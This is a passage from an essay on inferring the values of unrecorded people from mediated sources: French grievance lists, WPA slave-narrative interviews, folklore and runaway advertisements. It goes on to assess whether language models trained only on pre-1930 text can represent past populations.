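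The results show that educated people would have represented the villages badly. Censorship was among the ten most common subjects for both the nobility and the Third Estate, but Markoff's *Peasants Protest* (1990) reports that it ranked 233rd in the parish cahiers. Parishes made fewer demands, with an average of 40 compared with 158 for the nobility and 234 for the Third Estate, but that alone wouldn't push censorship so far down the order. All three groups complained a great deal about tax. Markoff finds that people who complained about tax privileges didn't always give a principle or agree on one. Everyone's moral duty to contribute mattered more to them than the exact formula. The villagers of Lassay, who left almost no other writing, set a fairly precise standard of fairness when they accepted that a public registry of documents was useful and asked only that its fees cover no more than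 the cost of running it.

Shapiro and Markoff also found that villages where the lord's own judge chaired the meeting complained about the lord's rights, such as the dues he collected, just as often and as strongly as villages without such a judge in the chair. The rules required the lord's judge to chair many village meetings, and some historians had assumed that this silenced such complaints.

Other pressures did affect what villagers wrote in their cahiers. The harvest of 1788 had been catastrophic, grain prices were soaring, and food riots were the main form of rural protest while the cahiers were being written. Yet under 1% of the parish cahiers contain complaints about food supplies or prices. An AI that ranked villagers' concerns by how often they mentioned them would put food near the bottom. Shapiro and Markoff suspect that assemblies avoided the subject because it divided families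 with grain to sell from families who had to buy it.

The nobility kept quiet for a different reason. They met in the same towns and at the same time as the Third Estate, and could tell which arguments they would lose. More than a fifth of their cahiers don't mention the lords' rights at all, although these rights brought in money and prestige. Nobles were less likely to defend a particular right the more the Third Estate discussed it (a correlation of −0.69 across the dozen rights that nobles discussed most).

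Shapiro and Markoff therefore call the cahiers "strategic statements of collectivities". This limits what a count of them can establish. Suppose 60% of villages, all equally large, demanded the abolition of a due, each by a vote of at least 51%. If nobody in the other villages agreed, support among the men who could attend could have been as low as about 31%. If the other villages left the demand out to avoid a quarrel with the lord, support could have been close to 100%.

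### Interviews with people who had been enslaved

Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, an American jobs program, interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved before 1865. Facing South's *Oral History of Slavery* traces the method to historians at Southern and Fisk, two Black universities, who started such work in the late 1920s to study a largely illiterate population from its own point of view.

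Interviewers for the Slave Narrative Collection reached under 2% of surviving formerly enslaved people, according to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*. They did not choose interviewees at random. Most interviewees lived in towns, near the interviewers' offices, although most Black Americans over 85 lived in rural areas. The interviews took place more than 70 years after emancipation, and most interviewees had known slavery only as children or adolescents.

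Most interviewers were white, and some came from families that had owned slaves. The interviewees were old and poor, and lived under racial segregation that white people enforced with violence. Some thought the interviewer could get them a pension. *No'm, I aint tellin' no lies. It de gospel truf* (Whitwell, 2020) quotes Martin Jackson, a former slave from Texas, who explained that many former slaves told the truth about slavery only behind closed doors, and described how kind their masters had been when the door was open.

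Susan Hamlin, a formerly enslaved woman in Charleston, South Carolina, gave one interview to a white writer and another to a Black writer. Jessie Butler, the white writer, let Hamlin believe that Butler was from the welfare office. In Butler's typescript, published by History Matters as *Interview with Ex-Slave*, Butler asks whether it wasn't fair for the owner to keep Hamlin's wages, since he fed and clothed her. Hamlin agrees and repeatedly calls him a good man. Augustus Ladson, the Black writer, recorded her name as Hamilton. In his version, published by History Matters as *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, she describes women being hung from a ceiling and whipped until they stopped breathing, while the other slaves had to watch.

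Ladson's version isn't a neutral transcript either. Both writers took notes and summarised them afterwards, according to *Who Is the Interviewer?*, a History Matters guide to oral history. But both accounts describe sales that separated families. Hamlin told Butler that owners sometimes sold a baby while its mother was away, and that the mother screamed when she found out. She told Ladson she heard people scream day and night as buyers took their relatives. What she said about families is more credible than anything that appears in only one version, because two very different interviewers recorded it.

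The historian Paul Escott analysed the collection together with earlier interviews from Fisk. Of the people who spoke to white interviewers, 72% rated their food under slavery as good, compared with 46% of those who spoke to Black interviewers. Unfavourable attitudes to the former master appeared in 26% of answers to white interviewers and 39% of answers to Black interviewers.

*I ain’t tellin’ white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018), an undergraduate statistics thesis at Yale, compared word counts in 286 interviews by Black writers and 1,177 by white writers. The thesis describes the counts as adjusted for interview length, but they appear to be plain counts, because multiplying each average by the number of interviews gives whole numbers. The Black writers' interviews were longer, at about 1,020 words compared with 741, so the last two columns of the table convert the counts to a rate.

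| Words | White interviewer, per interview | Black interviewer, per interview | White interviewer, per 1,000 words | Black interviewer, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whips, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| patrollers (who hunted runaways) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Klan and similar | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

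When interview length is taken into account, people used the words for whipping about twice as often with Black interviewers, while the gap for "beat" and "hurt" shrinks to about a fifth. This adjustment may be too large, because people who felt safe probably talked longer.

Some of the difference could come from the states rather than the interviewers, since Black writers did most of the interviews in Florida and none in North Carolina. Kambhampati repeated the count for Arkansas alone and found the same pattern. One Arkansas figure looks wrong, however. An average of 2.46 whipping words in 161 interviews by Black writers makes 396 mentions, but the full count has only 330 in all 286 interviews. Kambhampati also calls the significance tests only "illustrative", because the interviews were not a random sample. Very few of the interviewers were Black, so a handful of people's habits of questioning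 could also account for part of the gap.

Distortion continued after the interview ended. Lula Cottonham Walker said owners whipped people for praying and singing, among other things, and her interviewer advised the editor to cut this as preposterous. If she was right, it is strong evidence of how much prayer mattered to the people who risked it. When the Reverend W. B. Allen described torture in Georgia, his interviewer recorded the account faithfully but added a long argument for disbelieving it. Whitwell points out that former slaves in several other states described the same kinds of violence. The Library of Congress reports that most of what editors deleted in Texas conflicted with white ideas about proper race relations. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) describes the historian Catherine Stewart's similar finding that it mattered a great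 deal who did the interviewing and editing. *Slave Narratives Collection* explains that stereotypes of Black speech influenced what most interviewers thought they were hearing, so even the spelling is unreliable evidence of how people talked.

The distortion depended on the topic. Herman Lantz studied what the interviewees said about their families and found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected the overall picture. People could talk about their brothers and sisters without seeming to accuse anyone. A researcher studying family loyalty can therefore use many more of the interviews than one studying attitudes to slaveholders.

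### Stories that collectors wrote down

Unlike trial records and interviews, which preserve what individuals said, folklore preserves stories that a community kept telling, often for generations. It is one of the few sources for peoples who had no writing.

Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, both economists, studied folklore on a large scale in *Folklore* (2021). They used a catalogue by the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin, who spent decades reading published collections. It records which of more than 2,500 motifs, or story elements, appeared among each of nearly 1,000 peoples. The economists first checked whether the motifs matched known facts about where and how these peoples lived. Then people and software classified motifs by theme, such as whether a trickster gets away with cheating or suffers for it.

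Societies whose stories more often showed men as dominant and women as submissive tended to give women a lower position, both in the past and today. Where stories more often showed the trickster being punished, people today are more trusting. These correlations don't show that the stories caused the attitudes, but they do suggest that the catalogue, though only a list of plots, contains information about values.

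Several people shaped each tale before it became data. A traveller, missionary or scholar chose which tellers to visit and which stories to keep. A translator and an editor followed, then Berezkin, who reduced each tale to a sentence or two, and finally the classifiers. If early collectors mostly listened to old men, women's versions are missing. Prudish collectors left out obscene tales. Peoples whom scholars studied more have more recorded motifs. Michalopoulos and Xue control for the number and dates of the publications behind each people's entry, which helps correct for unequal attention but can't restore what every collector omitted.

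Stories also don't make clear what their tellers approved of. People may tell tales of a clever thief because they admire him, or because they enjoy hearing about behaviour they would never tolerate from a neighbour. And we can't tell from a catalogue of a whole people's stories who in the village disliked the stories.

### What people did

People who could not write could still show what they valued through their actions. Actions can be more convincing than answers to an interviewer because people often suffered for what they did, but somebody else usually still had to record the actions. For example, slaveholders advertised in newspapers for runaways they wanted to recapture. They had reason to describe the runaway accurately, and they often guessed that he had gone to find a wife or mother sold to another district. These advertisements are evidence of how much enslaved people valued their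 families.

John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger found in *Runaway Slaves* (1999) that about four in five people in advertisements for runaway slaves were men. But people choose from the options they have, so this does not mean that men wanted freedom four times as much as women did. An invented calculation shows how the gap could arise even if both wanted it equally.

Suppose a man and a woman both value freedom at 100 and capture at −50, and each has a 40% chance of escaping. The man's expected gain from running is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so he runs. The woman would have to leave her small child behind, which she values at −60, so her expected gain is 10 − 60 = −50, and she stays. If an army that protects runaways then camps nearby, she can take the child and has a 90% chance of escaping. Her expected gain becomes 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, so she leaves, although she values freedom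 the same as before.

The 1860 US census counted 803 fugitives in a year among nearly four million enslaved people, or about 0.02%. That was certainly an undercount, and it leaves out the many people who hid nearby for a time and came back. Historians estimate that about half a million people fled to Union troops during the Civil War, between 1861 and 1865, when the troops were within reach. An AI that used the rate of flight in 1860 to infer how many enslaved people wanted freedom would have concluded that hardly any did.

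Strikes also show what people would give up for something. In the twelfth century BC, the men who built the Egyptian kings' tombs stopped work because their grain rations were late, and a scribe recorded it. Strikers usually risk their pay, so a strike is better evidence of a serious grievance than a complaint alone. But some people join to avoid their neighbours' anger, and others who share the grievance stay at work because they need the pay to feed their children.

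A dying person who could not write could still dictate a will. English village wills often open with a pious statement, and historians once used these statements to trace the spread of Protestant belief. Margaret Spufford showed in the 1970s that the wording often depended on the scribe, since the same scribe used the same formula for different people. The gifts are better evidence of what the dying person valued. A widow who left her best cow to a niece and nothing to a nephew made a choice that no formula explains, but she may have left him out because she knew that custom already entitled him to the land.

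Conduct is most informative about what people wanted when they gave up something to take a real alternative. What they put up with when they had little choice shows almost nothing about their wishes.

### Doubts about recovering the unrecorded

Some scholars doubt that records made by the powerful can reveal the views of the people they ruled, however carefully the records are read. The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak made the best-known case for this doubt in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). She borrowed the term *subaltern* from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci and used it for people cut off from the institutions through which others make themselves heard.

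Spivak's main example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. British officials claimed to be saving the women, and Indian defenders of the practice replied that the women wanted to die. Spivak found both claims throughout the records, but no widow's own account. A researcher could collect thousands of pages of these records and still have only men's conflicting claims about what the women wanted.

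Spivak's second example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody would think an illicit pregnancy was the reason, yet people later explained her death by a love affair. Spivak concluded that "the subaltern cannot speak". She later called the sentence inadvisable and explained that speaking also requires somebody who can hear. The problem is therefore worse than missing records, because an AI that interpreted Bhaduri's death with assumptions learned from the people around her would repeat their mistake even if the corpus contained the evidence against it.

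In *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery, writes about two African girls whose deaths led to the trial of John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*. An Admiralty court sitting at the Old Bailey acquitted him in 1792. One of the girls is mentioned only briefly in the trial, under the name Venus. Hartman had wanted to write about a friendship between the two, but decided she had no right to because nothing in the records could support it. She proposes a method she calls critical fabulation, in which the writer rearranges what the records contain and imagines what might have happened, while making plain that nobody can know. Its purpose is to show what has been lost, and the imagined parts are not evidence of what the girls valued.

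Working historians mostly accept these warnings but still use the records. They answer that recorders distort in particular directions for particular reasons, which a careful reader can work out. Ginzburg looked for answers that the judges hadn't expected, and Escott compared what interviewers of different races recorded. The Library of Congress argues that trying to understand slavery without the interviews would be far more hazardous than using them. It quotes Hartman herself, who wrote in an earlier book, *Scenes of Subjection* (1997), that the interviews remain important for understanding everyday life under slavery, although nobody can fully reconstruct that experience from them. Shapiro and Markoff go further and deny that there is any pure private opinion to recover. People answering modern opinion polls also adjust what they say to the age, sex and clothes of the person asking.

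The two sides want partly different things. Spivak and Hartman want to know what a particular woman would have said for herself, which a record by someone else can rarely supply. Historians can often settle for something true about a group. But the historians' methods depend on finding recorders with different interests, or an answer that the recorder had no reason to invent. Susan Hamlin had two interviewers. The widows in Spivak's example had two sets of spokesmen, but neither set had much reason to report anything the widows said that didn't suit its own purposes.

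### Whether a value existed and how common it was

A single believable record can refute the claim that nobody outside the elite held a particular value. The trial of Menocchio, a miller in sixteenth-century Friuli, shows that at least one such person favoured religious toleration, but not what share of villagers agreed with him. To estimate that share, a researcher would need to know how people got into the records and how often they told the recorder the truth.

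Escott's figures show how much depends on the second of these. Suppose the Black and white interviewers met similar people, and nobody who liked a former master pretended otherwise. The share of unfavourable answers is then the share of people who resented their masters, multiplied by the chance that a resentful person admitted it. Dividing 26% by 39% shows that resentful people were about two-thirds as likely to admit it to a white interviewer as to a Black one. But it doesn't give the true share:

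- If everyone was frank with Black interviewers, 39% resented their masters.
- If three in four resentful people were frank with them, 52% did.
- If half were, 78% did.

The comparison shows that people expressed less resentment to white interviewers than they felt, but not how much they felt. If some people exaggerated their resentment to please Black interviewers, even 39% could be too high.

People have nevertheless counted the interviews as if they were votes. In the 1990s, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans taught a course at a community college in North Carolina and used the interviews to claim that 70% of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenged the course. An AI that tallied favourable and unfavourable statements could make the same claim without any political motive.

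An AI can learn from mediated records that some enslaved people condemned slavery, some villagers wanted everyone to pay tax, and some workers believed they owned their scraps. That is enough to stop it from assuming that everyone agreed with the people who wrote, whatever one decides about whose values should count. Establishing the majority that Davis's rule requires is much harder with such records, unless circumstances change and people can act on what they had been afraid to say.

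## What language models trained only on old text represent

Historians have to work through mediated records one case at a time. Some researchers hope to work faster with a *historical language model*, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Such a model will produce an answer to almost any question, including questions that nobody asked people at the time. An AI learning from a fixed corpus could question the model instead of searching the records. This would help with premise 3, that the records represent the people who lived, only if the answers reflect the views of more people than the records do.

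### How researchers build one

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that really came next in its training text get higher probabilities. A person's influence on the model therefore depends on how much of their writing is in that text. A man who published ten books has roughly ten times the influence of a man who published one, and a woman who left nothing in print has influence only through what other people wrote about her.

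*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a language model built from English text dating from 1700 to 1913. The corpus has 54 billion tokens, mostly from the nineteenth century.

| Source | Tokens (millions) | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Books from Harvard Library's collections | 52,736 | 97.68% |
| Books from the British Library | 915 | 1.69% |
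| Parliamentary debates | 193 | 0.36% |
| Royal Society papers | 70 | 0.13% |
| Old Bailey trials | 39 | 0.07% |
| A collection of literary texts | 31 | 0.06% |
| Dialogues, tracts, pamphlets and other prose | 1.2 | Under 0.01% |

The Old Bailey trials, in which servants and street sellers testify, supply about 0.07% of the corpus's tokens. Adding every word of the printed *Proceedings* would raise their share only to about 0.3%. The builders could train on the trials more often than on the books, but they would have to decide how much more often without any guidance from the corpus.

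Much of the work of preparing old text for training is keeping later text out, because libraries attach modern material to old documents. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses. They also removed the lines crediting the shorthand writers and editors of the Old Bailey trials. Removing those credits discards information about who recorded the words, which historians use to judge how far to trust the record.

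TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about two and a half passes through the corpus. It correctly answers 43.3% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of that gap must come from vocabulary and science newer than 1913.

After this training, a model only continues text. For example, Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes a small model that continued "It was the year of our Lord 1834" with protests and petitions in the streets of London. To make a model answer questions, builders tune it on example questions with good answers. Examples written today would introduce modern attitudes, so Luo and colleagues took every answer from a document written before 1913. A program rejected any answer that used a word missing from its source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the".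 Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people checked. A version of TypewriterLM tuned on those questions and their answers wrote questions for 287,860 more answers. Luo and colleagues also used a modern model to filter the question-answer pairs for quality, so present-day standards still affected the selection.

Talkie, one of the largest historical models, has 13 billion parameters. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly identifies the US president in 1936, so some later text got into the training data.

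The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, writes in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that it became much better at conversation after tuning on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). He thinks this tuning shifted its conversational manner from the 1920s back towards the late Victorian period. This matters for studying values, since an etiquette manual tells readers what they ought to approve of, often because many of them were behaving differently.

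### Why a modern model is no substitute

Telling a modern chatbot to answer as a Victorian is far easier than training a model from scratch, but the chatbot has also been trained on later text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed. They trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, each on text ending at a set date between 1913 and 1946.

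Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether prompting could make GPT-4o write convincing period prose. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate program then estimated when each continuation was written. They compared these estimates with the program's estimates for real passages, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example of period prose and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

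Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked much better by this measure. A small version of GPT-4o scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages. People were better at telling the model's writing from real period text. Underwood and colleagues chose topics that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which doctors in 1914 often blamed on a fungus. They showed experts four answers to each question, one of them from a real period source, and asked them to pick the real one. The experts picked it 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

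In an earlier attempt, experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914, but they agreed only moderately and often had to look things up. One difficulty was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who checks a model's account of past values will have the same difficulty, because their own idea of the period is also modern.

Newer models have surpassed the earlier results for style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. They started with a random selection of library books, then deliberately added books by women, a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. Most answers come word for word from the texts. Many questions specify who should be speaking. One asks what Baman Das Basu, an Indian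 nationalist historian, would have said in 1922 about the importance of the British official Thomas Macaulay to Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, while a wrong answer taken from an 1882 British government report gives it to Macaulay.

In one version of the test, models write their own answers, and a modern model compares these with the real passages and wrong answers. The table's scores run from 0 to 100. For most questions that require writing to suit a context, Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that a real period passage averages 90.

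| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to suit a context | Knowledge and inference | Style fits the date | Prose passes as authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
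| GPT-5.4, told the wrong context | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

Matching a period's prose is a different skill from matching what its writers had to say. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote by far the most authentic prose, but GPT-6 Astra did much better on content, though it still sounded like a language model. An AI's designers could easily mistakenly trust the fine-tuned model because its prose sounds authentic.

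Underwood and colleagues found that when the newest models imitate old prose, they also exaggerate whatever departs from today's norms, for instance by making female characters excessively pious. Johansen and colleagues had found that language models make the opposite error when they interpret old texts, reading modern ideas into them. A modern model can therefore make people of the past seem either too different from us or too similar, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

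Even a modern model that imitated the past perfectly would be a poor choice for Davis's purpose. Davis went back to the dead to avoid the influence of AI systems, but what a modern model learns about 1850 comes partly from later writing, including writing by people whom AI systems may already be influencing.

### The hope of surveying past populations

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using historical language models as stand-ins for people psychologists can no longer study. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote their training text. Researchers could then give modern surveys and experiments to a simulated Roman or Viking.

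Michael Varnum, a psychologist at Arizona State University, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that psychologists now have to infer past attitudes from indirect evidence such as divorce records or the words in books. He also cited a study that repeated 70 large survey experiments with simulated modern participants and got results that correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. That correlation is impressive, but it shows only that the two sets of results rise and fall together, and it would be just as high if every simulated figure were 20 points too large. Researchers could calculate it only because they had the real people's answers.

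Varnum acknowledged that the surviving texts come mostly from an educated elite. He suggested two remedies and called both imperfect. Researchers could adjust the model or weight its answers using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. They could also check its answers against other historical evidence.

### Correcting for class with today's differences

The first correction applies today's difference between classes to the past, which works only if class affected people's values then as it does now. In an invented example, 40% of well-off people and 60% of poor people today agree that family duties should come before a person's own plans. A model trained on text from 1850, written mostly by the well-off, gives 70% agreement for the well-off of that time. Adding today's gap of 20 points gives 90% for the labourers of 1850. If labourers were nine-tenths of the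 population, the corrected estimate for everyone is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90% = 88%.

| Labourers of 1850 who really agreed | Whole population | Model's figure (70%) | Corrected figure (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 18 points too low | Correct |
| 70% | 70% | Correct | 18 points too high |
| 50% | 52% | 18 points too high | 36 points too high |

In the last row, labourers cared less about family duties than the well-off did, perhaps because they had left home to work at twelve. In this case, the correction doubles the error. The correction needs no answers from labourers, whereas ordinary reweighting at least uses answers from some labourers who left records.

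There are good reasons to doubt that class differences stay the same over time. The poor in rich countries today have nearly all been to school, so no group in surveys of those countries resembles labourers who couldn't read. Researchers could survey people elsewhere who never went to school, but those people still live with phones, clinics and modern governments. The French grievance lists of 1789 show that a class difference can be peculiar to its time. Censorship was a leading subject in the lists of nobles and townsmen but ranked far lower in those of the villages. Researchers probably could not have predicted this difference from any survey taken today.

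Researchers who correct for selection bias can also assume the answer they are looking for. Varnum would like to use historical models to test whether men and women in the past differed, as they do now, in how many sexual partners they wanted. Men wrote most of the surviving text. If researchers corrected for this using today's differences between men and women, the model would show those differences regardless of what women in the past wanted.

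Still, some class effects may be general. If poverty made people more cautious in dozens of countries with very different schools and economies, it would be reasonable to suspect that it did so in 1850. Researchers could also try a range of gaps and report the range of results. In the example, any gap from −20 to +20 points gives agreement between 52% and 88%, so researchers could conclude that most people agreed, but not exactly how many.

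Another possible fix is to prompt the historical model to answer as a washerwoman. Its answers then depend on text in which washerwomen speak, most of which was written by novelists, employers and reformers. They are a kind of mediated record, but a worse one than a court transcript, because nobody can identify the recorder or see what questions the washerwoman was answering.

Varnum's second repair, checking against other evidence, is sounder, but the evidence has to be independent of the model. If TypewriterLM's answers about theft agreed with Old Bailey testimony, that would be weak support, because its corpus includes Old Bailey trials. Surveys rarely go back far enough. According to *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, even the World Values Survey covers only a few decades.

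### The validity ladder

Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that language models trained only on old text model the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation have all skewed those archives. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" with three rungs, for claims about texts, discourse and populations. How much checking a result needs depends on which kind of claim a researcher makes. A hypothetical example about the beating of children in Victorian Britain shows how the evidence needed might change from one rung to the next.

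| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Books in this corpus recommend beating more often than they condemn it | A count or a random sample of passages in the corpus |
| Discursive | Victorian writers on child-rearing generally recommended it | Works from outside the corpus, including cheap and little-known ones |
| Population-level | Most Victorian parents thought it right | Evidence about parents who never wrote on the subject |

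The jump from the first row to the last can be hard to notice when a model's answer begins with "I think" rather than "books of this kind often recommend".

### From the texts to the period's writing

Most of the tests so far support textual claims. Luo and colleagues gave several models short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Historical models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the closing dates of their training text, while those from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively level. This is good evidence that the training text mostly stops at those dates, but it doesn't test whether the models represent the years before them fairly.

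Breen's tests of Talkie, a language model trained only on old text, are also evidence about the textual record. When he asked 100 separate copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One answer gave the president as Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and another as James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. When he asked 70 copies for their profession, age and home, the answers overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number of them lived in London. Their professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor, a skilled typesetter.

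Those 70 answers all came from one model, unlike survey answers from 70 people. Asking 7,000 times would measure Talkie's tendencies more precisely without revealing more about the English-speaking world. The answers also may not reflect the period's writers, because the etiquette manuals used in tuning may have made gentlemen more common. To support a claim about the period's discourse, a researcher could ask the untuned model the same question and compare both models' answers with an independent list of who published at the time, such as publishers' catalogues. If the share of men were about the same in all three, the imbalance probably came from the period's publishing.

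*Chronologic* partly reaches the discursive rung, because its questions are about what a particular kind of writer would have said. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its score for writing to suit a context fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model was using the information about who was speaking. But it kept about four-fifths of its score, which suggests that much of what earns points on the test isn't specific to any group.

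Underwood and colleagues point out that a good written answer shows only that a model can produce at least one suitable response. A researcher studying values needs to know how common each view was among a group of writers. For that, they used the second version of the test, which compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong ones. Untuned Talkie did best of the models tested this way. It chose the real passage in 39.5% of gap-filling questions, against 10.8% for the much larger modern model Qwen 2.5 72B. On writing that suited a particular context, Talkie scored only 24.9%, with three to seven wrong answers alongside the real one.

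Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability a model gives to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country and kind of writing. They say that no model is yet good enough to provide a firm basis for this. To justify a claim about discourse, the model's probabilities would also have to match how often each view appears in a large set of works it had never trained on. Only a tenth of the questions in *Chronologic* have more than one real answer to compare with.

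Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would give the probability that somebody wrote a sentence, which can be very different from the share of people who agreed with it. For example, hardly anybody wrote that poisoning a neighbour's well is wrong, though most people presumably thought so. Comparing the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" in a sentence that already mentions poisoned wells would remove part of this problem, but the result would still reflect the views of the unusual people who raised the subject.

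### From the period's writing to its people

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) report asking the chatbot Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its reply was that it would not, and that the races should stay separate. In another reply, women were described as intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues object that a casual user who is told that the model is "from 1930" would take such statements as what people believed then. They describe the opinion about women as held largely by the white elite.

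They are right that the output can't show how widespread either opinion was. But their own description is also a claim about a population and needs evidence. Many white people outside the elite may have agreed with Talkie about the professor, while Black parents, whom the answer leaves out, had good reason to disagree. A single answer hides this kind of division. If 60% of the relevant text opposed something and 40% supported it, a model set to give its most probable answer would produce an opposing answer every time.

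Farr discussed the corpus with Talkie's builders five months before the release, and says they showed little interest in how to acknowledge its gaps. She and her co-authors want the builders to publish their training sources and design future models with historians. That would make textual claims much easier to check, but it wouldn't add the people missing from the corpus. Polay and colleagues say the handwritten, short-lived and multilingual sources needed for anything like a full archive don't exist in machine-readable form.

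Talking to a historical model can lower people's opinion of the moral values of past generations. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to the historical model Talkie or to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with the model and predicted how it would judge four situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Before and after these tasks, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 with Talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 with GPT-5.5.

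The experiment wasn't designed to answer the population-level question of whether 4.66 is closer to the truth than 5.49. Participants often asked Talkie about race and the position of women, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that these answers may have lowered its ratings for kindness and honesty. Everyone assigned to Talkie also predicted the same stored answer for each situation, which the researchers had usually chosen because it gave Talkie's most frequent verdict. The sessions had a median length of 22 minutes, and how far they moved people's opinions is a concern for anyone who relies on living experts to interpret people from the past.

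Yakura and colleagues regard a historical model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as "a person sampled from a historical population". They add that researchers can check a model of a whole era only against aggregate sources such as opinion polls, and only on questions that the polls included. The question about married women comes from a 1936 poll, taken some years after Talkie's corpus ends and during the Depression, which may have changed opinions about wives taking jobs.

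Where polls exist, researchers can check how well a model trained on old text represents a population. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used a model trained on text published through 2019 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives would answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic, which began after that text was published. Researchers could then compare the simulated answers with Americans' answers in polls. Nobody can make that comparison for 1850, when far fewer people wrote and there were no opinion polls to record what everyone else thought.

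Censuses go back further than polls, so they can be used to test models on earlier periods. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, a 2026 conference paper, examines how language models represent the structure of the US labour force from 1850 to 2024. Such a test can show whether a model overestimates the share of physicians and underestimates the share of farmhands. But a model could get every occupation's share right and still attribute to farmhands opinions that only physicians held.

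Researchers were making the same inference from writing to people before they had historical models. Nicolas Baumard, one of Varnum's co-authors, and his team reported in 2022 that economic growth had led to more romantic love stories. According to Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?*, his explanation is that affluence let people think beyond survival, to things such as love. That may be true, but richer societies also have more people with the time and money for stories, so authors could have written more romances even if nobody's feelings about love had changed. Evidence outside literature, such as what couples told church courts about why they had married, would help distinguish the two explanations.

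A direct test of how well a model represents a population would need a large body of ordinary people's opinions that builders could leave out of training, and the French grievance lists would suit this well. Breen imagines using tax, court and family records to simulate a thousand ordinary French people of the late eighteenth century and having them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. He says this wouldn't reveal what happened in 1789. But researchers could train a French model on everything except the grievance lists, ask the simulated villagers for their complaints, and see whether censorship ranked near the bottom. If it did, that would justify some trust in the model's output about other villages in 1789, although that output would still reflect what assemblies were willing to put in writing.

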